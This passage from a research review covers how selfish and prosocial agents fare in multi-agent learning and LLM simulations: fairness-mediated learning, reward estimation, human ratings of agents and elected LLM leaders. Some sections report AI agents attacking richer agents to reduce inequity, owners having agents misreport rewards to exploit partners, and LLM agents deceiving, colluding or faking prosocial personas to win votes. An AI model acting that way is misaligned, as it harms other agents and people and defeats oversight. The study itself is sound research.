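Their other solution, which did not need sorting, kept the reward networks in a separate population and gave one network to all five players in a group. Policies still spread according to each agent's own return, but a reward network spread according to the total return of the groups that used it, so favoring one player at the others' expense did not help it spread. Groups with evolved shared networks did as well as groups under assortative matching and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues.

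The groups that succeed here have no variety of orientation, since all five players have the same reward function. Assortative matching also puts similar agents together. Neither result is evidence that selection would maintain a group with selfish, prosocial and competitive members.

The agents that shared a reward network still had separate policies, so they could take different roles. Equality was generally lower in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group's return was high. A division of labour between cleaners and pickers could explain this, although Wang and colleagues did not measure roles.

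Selection also produced different preferences in the two games. In Cleanup, a simple network was enough, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as rewarding an agent when others earn apples. The Harvest networks had two large weights with opposite signs, which may have encouraged agents to keep others from taking too much. A mixture of orientations that suits one game could therefore lose its advantage in the other.

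### When selfish learning stops paying

Selection can favour social preferences among randomly matched individuals if they interact long enough to change each other's behaviour. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of learning. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A fairness-mediated learner keeps changes that either raise the pair's total payoff or reduce the difference between the two payoffs.

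At each learning step, the fairness-mediated learner pursues the larger total with probability

$$\omega = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\pi_X - \pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the smaller difference otherwise, where $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$ are the players' payoffs and $\sigma$ is its tolerance for inequality. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it almost always tries to raise the total when the payoffs are nearly equal. At a difference of 0.1 points it does so 61% of the time, and at a difference of 0.3 points only about 1% of the time.

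The main test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 2. A strategy consists of the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. When two selfish learners played each other, only about 6% of runs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When a selfish learner played a fairness-mediated learner, most runs ended in mutual cooperation.

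McAvoy and colleagues traced how such a pair escapes from mutual defection. The payoffs are equal at first, so the fairness-mediated learner tries to raise the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff, but it can now make its cooperation depend on what its partner does. Once cooperation is the best reply to its strategy, even a selfish partner learns to cooperate.

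### How the speed of selection decides the winner

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete in a population. Players met at random and stayed with the same partner while they learned. After a set number of learning steps, the rule whose users had earned more became more common.

| Learning steps before selection | Result in the main test |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 20 | selfish learning takes over |
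| about 20 to 60 | the rule that starts out common enough takes over |
| more than about 60 | fairness-mediated learning takes over |

Selfish learning wins when selection is fast because early attempts to cooperate lower a learner's score before its partner has had time to respond. With enough time, those attempts bring a net gain. When selection used payoffs from the end of learning, fairness-mediated learners spread through the population even if they started as one in a thousand.

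They did so even though a selfish learner always earned at least as much as its fairness-mediated partner, because selection depends on each type's average payoff across the population, not on who earns more within a pair. When nearly everyone is selfish, a typical selfish learner has a selfish partner, and the two usually earn nothing. A rare fairness-mediated learner usually reaches cooperation, which is worth about 1 point per round. Its partner also benefits, but few selfish learners have such a partner.

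The result also held in the other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma tested and in Stag Hunt. In Chicken, it depended on whether a pair earns more by taking turns than by always cooperating. If taking turns earns more, as it does in the Melting Pot version, selfish learning may survive even when agents have a long time to learn.

In those games, selfish learners already tend to reach the highest total payoff, though they may share it unequally. A fairness-mediated learner can make the shares more equal but cannot raise the average. Selection in this model depends only on average payoffs, so equalizing the shares gives the fairness-mediated learner no advantage.

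These results do not show that a fixed prosocial angle would survive. In a two-player game, trying to raise the total payoff is the same as having a weighted-sum angle of 45°. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learner with only that goal tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. A learner trained only for equality produced equal but low payoffs. Fairness-mediated learning worked because the learner's priorities changed whenever its partner was earning more.

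The two rules did not settle into lasting coexistence in the main test either, though each could take over under some conditions. Tuning may have helped fairness-mediated learning, since the researchers chose $\sigma$ separately for each game, mostly to maximise that rule's payoff against a selfish learner. They report similar results with a single value of 0.25 for all their main examples.

The long partnerships matter too. In the orchard experiments, agents got new partners every episode, so if an agent taught a partner to cooperate, other agents would often get the benefit. McAvoy and colleagues calculated that fairness-mediated learning does even better when players interact with only a few neighbours on a network, where they are more likely to meet their own type.

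They also reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program, without knowing what their opponent was. Participants could earn the most by cooperating with either of two programs, but one of these took most of the gains. Cooperation started at 31.3% against both. By the last three rounds, it had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but was only 33.3% against the other. Purely selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both. The data fit a concern for fairness, but cannot show whether selection produced it.

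### Selfish agents in an energy exchange

Two types can also coexist for a long time because neither has much of an advantage. Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020), in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*, simulated 96 households that each wanted electricity in four one-hour slots a day. The system assigned slots at random, and households could then propose swaps. A household's satisfaction was the share of its preferred slots it received.

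Selfish households accepted a swap only if it gave them a slot they wanted. Social households also accepted swaps that helped the other household without making themselves worse off. At the end of each day, some households compared their satisfaction with that of another household chosen at random. If the other household was more satisfied, they copied its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in satisfaction.

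The two types started in equal numbers. Neither disappeared within the 500 simulated days, and the population often stayed close to an even split. The social type became more common when households could make 50 swaps a day. When they could make more than 150 and half the households compared themselves each day, the balance began to shift towards the selfish type.

This mixture probably persists for a different reason than the one in Chicken. In Chicken, each type does better when it is less common, so selection restores the balance. Here, accepting a neutral swap leaves a social household no worse off, and selfish households benefit from these swaps as much as social ones do. The two types therefore have similar satisfaction, so selection does little to change the mixture. One type might still have disappeared in a longer simulation.

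In another version, social households kept a record of favours and accepted a neutral swap only from a household that had done them a favour. Selfish households, which never did favours, could no longer benefit from the others' generosity, and copying almost eliminated them. This is a simple form of assortative matching, because the benefits of being social go mainly to other social households.

Keeping records also made social households behave selfishly at first, because they started with no favours to repay. They needed about 100 days to reach nearly the best possible satisfaction. Even after 500 days, populations that kept records were only slightly more satisfied than those that did not, so removing selfish agents changed the population's composition much more than its welfare.

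Brooks and colleagues also found that more copying could slow the removal of selfish households. When every household compared itself with another each day, some selfish ones gained imitators only because they had been lucky in the initial allocation.

### Agents that selection cannot remove

A designer can also keep a type in the population by exempting it from selection. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) modelled AI agents with fixed rules among simulated people who imitate whoever earns more. Both groups play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

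The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Proposers offer either half the money or a tenth of it. Strict receivers refuse the low offer, and lenient ones accept either. The model also includes AI agents that always make fair offers, or ones that always refuse low offers. People can copy these agents, but the agents never change their behavior.

The strict receivers had a much larger effect. When people paid little attention to differences in payoff, a single AI receiver was enough to make both human populations fair nearly all the time. When people almost always copied higher earners, the same result took about 58 AI receivers, and AI proposers alone had no effect.

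Fair offers fail because they give receivers no reason to be strict. A lenient receiver accepts every fair offer and also collects the low ones. Lenient receivers make low offers profitable, since the proposer keeps 0.9 of the money when a low offer is accepted. AI receivers reduce that profit by rejecting low offers. With 58 of them and 100 lenient humans, a low offer earns an average of 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a fair one. If 13 of the humans became strict, fair offers would earn more.

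The Prisoner's Dilemma example has a similar problem. Defectors earn $1 + x$ more than cooperators, so permanently adding unconditional cooperators would increase the defectors' lead without helping cooperation spread. For cooperation to spread, the added agents would have to change which behaviour earns the higher payoff.

Song and colleagues therefore designed an AI proposer that makes a fair offer only to receivers it predicts would refuse a low one. This rewards strictness, and about eight such agents were enough even when people almost always copied higher earners. However, the model assumes the agents predict receivers' responses perfectly. The sizes of the two offers also affected these agents' success more than they affected the success of the unconditional agents.

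The model cannot show whether a mixture would last among people, because it assumes that new strategies appear rarely enough for each to take over or die out before the next one. Each human population is therefore nearly always uniform. The only permanent difference is the one the designer built in, between people who imitate and agents that cannot change.

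## How far do the results carry over to real deployments?

Agents with different orientations still behave differently when they play with people, and some social preferences still produce cooperation when agents cannot see one another's rewards. But most of the experiments that relax the original assumptions give every agent in a group the same preference, so they are better evidence about social preferences in general than about mixtures of them.

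The main SVO experiments rely on four conditions that are easy to arrange in a simulator. Each agent's training signal includes the others' rewards, a point is worth the same to every agent, all agents have the same abilities, and one team of researchers chooses every agent's orientation. None of these conditions has to hold when agents belong to different owners.

### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

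A simulator can give an agent the average reward of the other agents throughout training, but companies may not share this information. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, competing manufacturers of self-driving cars have no reason to tell one another their cars' objectives.

Their solution is for each agent to estimate the others' rewards from its own experience. The agent learns to predict its own reward from its action and what it observed before and after. It then applies this prediction to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. An agent that has eaten apples has learned that they are worth a point, so it credits a neighbour with a point for eating one. An agent that spends all its time cleaning could forget this, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps learning from them.

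The estimates replace the true rewards in an otherwise standard social preference. They can enter the agent's reward, as in the earlier experiments, or change how strongly training reinforces each action. With the second method, training reinforces an action more if the others did better than expected when the agent took it.

Mohamed and colleagues tested both methods in Clean Up with five agents, in Commons Harvest with seven, and in a small game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls. If at least three agents pull together, the door opens and each agent standing at it gets 10 points, so the best possible total is 17. The pull that completes a group of three raises the average of the other four agents by 5 points, which would outweigh the lost point for any weighted-sum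 agent above about 11°. But a pull achieves nothing unless at least two others pull at the same time, so even prosocial agents may have trouble discovering the solution.

The table compares SVO and inequity aversion with benevolence, which adds the others' average outcome to an agent's own reward. Each figure is an average over eight training runs. The researchers chose the settings for these runs in separate runs, to maximise total return.

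| Preference | Others' rewards | Escape Room total | Clean Up total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| SVO | true | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| SVO | estimated | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Benevolence | true | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence | estimated | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
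| Inequity aversion | true | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | estimated | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Clean Up, agents that used estimated rewards earned several times as much as selfish agents under all three preferences, and the poorest agent did much better than in groups with access to the true rewards. Inequity aversion worked especially well, with each of the five agents taking about a fifth of the apples and doing about a fifth of the cleaning. Under the other two preferences, the two poorest agents still did most of the cleaning.

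The SVO results are less encouraging in the other two games. In Commons Harvest, SVO agents with estimates earned no more than selfish ones. A control group whose agents only rescaled their own rewards earned 302. In Escape Room, the SVO result varied so widely between runs that some groups probably learned to escape while others did not.

Mohamed and colleagues attribute the weak Escape Room result to a limit on how much the agent can value the others. The SVO rows with estimates in the table use the method that reinforces actions. There, the weight on the others relative to the agent's own weight is

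$$\frac{\alpha\sin\phi}{1+\alpha\cos\phi},$$

which stays below $\tan\phi$ however large $\alpha$ becomes. With the settings chosen for Escape Room ($\phi = 60^\circ$ and $\alpha = 5$), the ratio is 1.24. Benevolence has no such limit.

### What the agents still need to know

The method doesn't give agents access to each other's objectives, but during training each agent still receives the other agents' observations and actions. For self-driving cars, this would mean having the camera footage and control inputs of a competitor's vehicles, which the competitor may guard as closely as its objectives.

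A further experiment limited each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 cells. An agent then had to judge another's situation from a part of the map it might never have seen from the other's position. Benevolent agents that estimated others' rewards still earned about 1,280 in Clean Up, compared with about 1,900 for those given the true rewards. Inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates earned nothing.

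The problem came from a forecast that the inequity-averse agents used, not from bad reward estimates, which still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or higher. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than it is, because apples will soon grow for it, so the method adds a prediction of its future rewards. This forecast had doubled the return in Clean Up when agents could see the whole map. With the smaller window, the forecast was wrong about how far ahead the others were, and adding it to agents with true rewards also reduced their return to zero.

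In each run, all the agents had the same preference with the same weights. A mixture would not necessarily break the reward estimates, because an apple gives a selfish agent and an altruist the same number of points from the game. The forecast of another agent's future earnings could be a bigger problem, because an agent bases it on what it would expect to earn in the other's position. An altruist that cleans whenever it can may therefore underestimate the future earnings of a selfish agent that never cleans. Mohamed and colleagues did not test this.

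### When a point means different things

An SVO angle sets how much weight an agent gives its own reward relative to another's, so its meaning depends on the units of both rewards. Suppose one delivery robot's reward counts minutes saved and its partner's counts seconds. If both robots have a weighted-sum angle of 45°, the first values each second its partner saves as much as a minute of its own. In a common unit, the first robot's angle is about 89°, which is almost purely altruistic, and the second's is about 1°, which is almost purely selfish.

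The orchard games avoid this problem because an apple is worth one point to everyone. Self-referenced estimates avoid it by having each agent measure everyone's outcomes in its own unit, but the agent then judges others' outcomes by its own values, which they may not share.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild version of this mismatch in Clean Up by making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the other three. Agents that used estimated rewards still cooperated. In the SVO groups, the poorest agent earned 121 with estimated rewards, compared with 16 with the true rewards.

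A group that wanted the highest total reward would give more apples to the agents that valued them more and leave more of the cleaning to the others. None of the groups did this reliably, even with access to the true rewards. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. Since agents that could see the difference in value did not act on it, the experiment cannot show how much harm results when agents cannot see it.

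The results leave out harder cases, where agents get their rewards from different things. An agent can estimate the value of an apple to another agent because it eats apples too. A delivery robot sharing a street with a cleaning robot has no such basis for estimating the cleaning robot's rewards, because they come from events the delivery robot has never experienced.

### Agents with unequal rewards or abilities

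If agents differ in what they can earn, a preference for equal rewards can lead them to attack one another. Demir, Aydın and colleagues found this in *Fairness over Equality* (2026), using a version of Harvest with ten agents. Five earned half a point per apple and five earned one and a half. Agents could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

The incentive comes from the target-angle formula. Suppose a low-reward agent and a high-reward agent each pick ten apples, earning 5 and 15 points respectively. If both have a target of 45°, their observed angles are 71.6° and 18.4°, so the formula penalises them equally for missing the target by 26.6°. The low-reward agent can reduce its penalty by keeping the other from picking apples.

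The trained agents appear to have learned to do this. Both types hit others about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were aiming at the high-reward ones. Inequity aversion failed in another way, with the low-reward agents so far behind that they stopped moving and the high-reward agents collecting the remaining apples.

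Demir and colleagues propose comparing how well each agent is doing relative to its own range. If $e_i$ is the agent's smoothed reward, its normalised value is

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, he gets six years and the other prisoner gets one. Both outcomes are 0.67 on the normalised scale, because each prisoner has done equally well given what was possible for him. Comparing raw sentences would make the prisoner with the conviction look like the victim even when he defects against a cooperator, since he then gets five years and the cooperator gets three.

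Normalising also fixes a problem with negative rewards. The original formula gives an observed angle of −45° both when an agent gains a point while the others lose one on average, and when it loses a point while the others gain one. It therefore cannot distinguish exploiting others from making a sacrifice for them. The normalised values always lie between 0 and 1, which removes the ambiguity.

One other change gives agents with more influence over the environment a larger penalty weight, which the designer sets by hand. Another limits what agents need to know. Each agent learns the normalised rewards of the agents it can see and passes on its latest estimates of the other agents' rewards.

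With all three changes, SVO agents in the unequal Harvest game stopped singling out the high-reward agents, and their returns rose. In Coins, agents with unequal rewards learned faster to leave each other's coins alone. The changes also helped when the agents had unequal abilities. In one version of Harvest where half the agents had a wider beam, the new method brought the two groups' behaviour closer together.

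This setup is closer to a mixed population than the experiments with unobserved rewards are, because agents can have different penalty weights. But the weights differ to compensate for unequal influence, not because the agents have different selfish or prosocial targets.

The normalisation also has a weakness, because it uses the best result an agent has achieved so far, which may be much less than the agent could have achieved in a better position. Suppose one agent's smoothed reward has never exceeded 1, while another's regularly reaches 5. Both get a normalised value of 1 at their own peaks, so the comparison hides the first agent's disadvantage. Someone still has to judge which differences are natural and which are unfair.

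### When no one chooses all the orientations

Demir and colleagues' agents still have to report their rewards honestly to nearby agents. An owner could gain by having its agent underreport its rewards, because prosocial partners would then treat that agent as worse off and might leave it more apples. Self-referenced estimates would be harder to manipulate this way because they depend on what an agent does and observes.

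Separate owners also have to decide how prosocial to make their agents. Suppose two companies each choose an angle of 0° or 60° and then let their agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent at 0° always defects and one at 60° always cooperates, so the companies now face the dilemma themselves, with the same payoffs as in the original game. Each company earns more by choosing 0°, whatever the other does.

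The choice is easier in Stag Hunt, where a prosocial agent can earn more for its owner by helping a partner learn to cooperate. It is also the only game in the Melting Pot tests where training with mixed partners gave a slight advantage. Designers who care about the whole population can also add AI agents with fixed behavior, as in the model where such agents made humans who learn by imitation act more fairly, but somebody has to pay for those agents.

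Even if cooperation benefits the group overall, owners may object to how the gains and losses are divided. In Escape Room, successful groups usually had the same three agents pull the lever in every episode, each losing a point while the other two gained ten. Mohamed and colleagues tried having each agent keep a running record of what everyone had scored and give less weight to its own gains if it had been ahead. With this record, inequity-averse agents shared the lever role. The lowest-scoring agent gained an average of 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

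The total fell because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, then 18% of the time exactly three will pull, as the researchers observed. Giving the agents better information about past earnings did not restore the lost return, which suggests they needed a way to communicate or a rule for taking turns.

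### How people judge selfish and prosocial agents

Owners may have a reason to choose prosocial agents if people can refuse to deal with selfish ones. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this with 501 people recruited online. (Kevin McKee also led the orchard experiments with mixed populations.) The participants played Coins, where a player who takes the partner's coin gains one point and the partner loses two.

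The researchers trained selfish agents with a target angle of 0° and prosocial agents with a target angle of 45°. Each agent learned by playing with a copy of itself, so neither had played with a person before the study. The selfish agents took every coin they could, while the prosocial ones learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing each of its chosen actions with probability 0.5.

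In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute episodes with these four agents and received 10 cents for every point they earned. After each episode, they rated the agent's warmth and competence. After every two episodes, they said which of the two agents they preferred.

People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both prosocial agents, even the clumsy one, to either selfish agent. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, which does less damage because it takes fewer coins.

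These preferences partly reflect how many points people earned. But McKee, Bai and Fiske found that the ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences beyond what their scores predicted. A second study, with 99 people, tested this after adding two points to every outcome, so that no one could lose points.

In a third study, 301 people each played one episode with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. As in the second study, a player got two points whenever the agent took a coin of the agent's own colour, and nothing when it took one of the player's colour. A prosocial agent therefore earned the player extra points, while a selfish one also took coins that the player could have collected for three points each. Again, people's ratings of the agent predicted their choices better than their scores did.

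These studies are stronger evidence than simulations that an orientation carries over to unfamiliar partners, because the partners were real people with money at stake. However, this is relatively easy in Coins, where an agent cooperates by leaving certain coins alone and doesn't need to understand its partner. In Cleanup, an agent must also notice when somebody else has stopped cleaning, and a person may behave very differently from the partners the agent trained with.

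The studies did not test mixed groups either. Each person played with one agent at a time, and the agents had only two orientations. Participants were also choosing a *partner*, whereas someone choosing an agent to negotiate or drive for them may prefer a selfish one, while hoping that everyone else's agents are prosocial. Partner choice would reward prosocial agents only if the people dealing with them can tell which agents are prosocial and avoid the others.

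### Giving an orientation in a prompt

Researchers can give a language-model agent an orientation without training it by describing a persona in the prompt, the model's input text. The model then acts as such a person might. The agents can all use the same model, so a mixed population needs only a few different descriptions.

A prompted persona differs from a reward weighting in that it sets no exact exchange rate between an agent's own points and its partners' points. With a weighting, training searches for behaviour that does well at a set rate. An agent prompted to be altruistic may not give up one point to gain its partner two, and even if it does, it may not make the same trade in another game. Giving each persona the slider measure would be one way to check.

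Trained agents and language models given a persona also fail in different ways. A trained agent with a high angle may never discover that cleaning the river helps the others. A language model's training data covers overfishing and shared resources, so it may produce the cooperative plan immediately. But it may also drop its persona or apply it inconsistently, and a new version of the model may respond differently to the same prompt. If a model with a prosocial persona takes fewer resources than one with a competitive persona, it may just be following its instructions. The result therefore shows less about what the orientation leads an agent to learn than the same result would in trained agents.

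*Why Are We Moral?*, by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), acknowledges this, attributing the behaviour of individual agents to the moral types in their prompts and treating only the population-level outcomes as emergent. The study also shows how much a persona's effect depends on the surrounding software. Another language model correctly identified an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time when agents had the full system for remembering, planning and checking their decisions, 78% without memory, and 67% with a basic design that had none of these parts.

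### Moral types in a hunter-gatherer simulation

Zhou and colleagues simulated a small prehistoric society with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents care about everyone, and reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern. Kin-focused agents care about relatives, and selfish agents care only about themselves. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have offspring of their own type. A type disappears when its last member dies, so the simulation includes selection as well as a mixture of dispositions.

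The researchers ran the society 20 times under four conditions. For each type, the table shows how many runs still had living members at step 80.

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All runs | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

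The survival counts add up to 34 over 20 runs, so some runs ended with more than one type. Mixtures may therefore be able to last for a while, but 80 steps may be too short to show whether they are stable. Each type also started with only two agents, so a little bad luck could eliminate a type.

Selfish agents survived least often, but this result was partly built into the simulation. Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as those that have offspring but give them no care. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, so selfish lineages were at a disadvantage regardless of how selfish agents treated unrelated partners.

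Comparisons between the other types are too uncertain to rank them in each condition. With scarce resources, universal and reciprocal agents differ by a single run. Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because unconditional helpers don't need to work out whom to trust. The runs with hidden types fit this explanation. They also cite the runs with less communication, but in those runs reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones.

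### Elected leaders with SVO personas

The shared-resource game in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) is a closer counterpart to the SVO experiments. In each cycle, eight agents privately decide how much of the resource to harvest. The remainder then grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed capacity. The game ends after six cycles, or earlier if the resource runs out. With a full stock of 100 units and an average growth factor of 2, each agent can take 6.25 units per cycle without shrinking the stock.

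Only the leaders had SVO personas. Faulkner and colleagues drew the leaders' angles from the four categories of the slider measure, but sampled altruists up to 90°, well beyond the slider's maximum. Some groups had no leader and others had one permanent leader. In the rest, four leaders with different personas proposed policies in every cycle, and the ordinary members elected one of them.

The table gives the total harvest and the number of cycles survived, averaged over ten runs, for two of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The second set of groups had 20 agents. Agents in both sets had instructions to be honest.

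| Leadership | GPT-4o, 8 agents: harvest | Cycles | GPT-4.1, 20 agents: harvest | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 105 | 1.5 |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 | 111 | 1.5 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 173 | 6.0 |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 | 137 | 4.5 |
| Elected, one candidate of each type | 179 | 3.9 | 160 | 5.8 |
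| Elected, mostly prosocial or altruistic candidates | 186 | 5.6 | 117 | 5.0 |
| Elected, mostly individualistic or competitive candidates | 171 | 3.9 | 207 | 6.0 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders. The comparison with permanent leaders depends heavily on which leaders the average includes. Among the GPT-4o groups in the table, those with permanent leaders averaged 167 and those with elected leaders averaged 179. Excluding the competitive leader raises the average for permanent leaders to 189. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than those under any elected arrangement.

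Elections are still useful if nobody knows in advance which leader is prosocial. Voters generally chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But groups with elections also had four agents with personas instead of one, and heard four proposals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of voting from the effect of a more varied group. Faulkner and colleagues could separate them by keeping the same four candidates and choosing the winner at random.

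The larger GPT-4.1 groups had the opposite ranking: the most selfish set of candidates produced the highest harvest. One likely reason is that the generous agents took too little. If the capacity was again 100 units, 20 agents could take 2.5 units each per cycle. Prosocial leaders took about 1.5 in most of these groups, and altruists took less than one. Competitive leaders took about 6.5 in the groups that elected their leaders, so they harvested some of what the others left. Altruists in the orchard games also sometimes left apples that nobody ate.

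Selfish candidates did not always help, however. When Faulkner and colleagues allowed GPT-4o agents to deceive one another, groups with mostly individualistic or competitive candidates harvested only 122 units and survived an average of 1.8 cycles. The value of a mixture therefore changed with the model, group size and whether the agents could lie.

An earlier experiment with language models in a game called Port of Mars also favoured less altruistic leaders. According to Faulkner and colleagues, its researchers suggested that selfish leaders were better at pressuring others into contributing to the colony's survival. In the harvesting game, by contrast, selfish leaders may have helped simply by using resources that would otherwise have gone to waste.

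Faulkner and colleagues mention computing networks, factory robots and autonomous vehicles as possible applications. For any such use, they advise repeating the study on the model involved, testing the system in isolation and introducing it in stages with constant monitoring. They also warn that agents might collude or manipulate the process for choosing leaders, so agents could use a prosocial persona to win votes.
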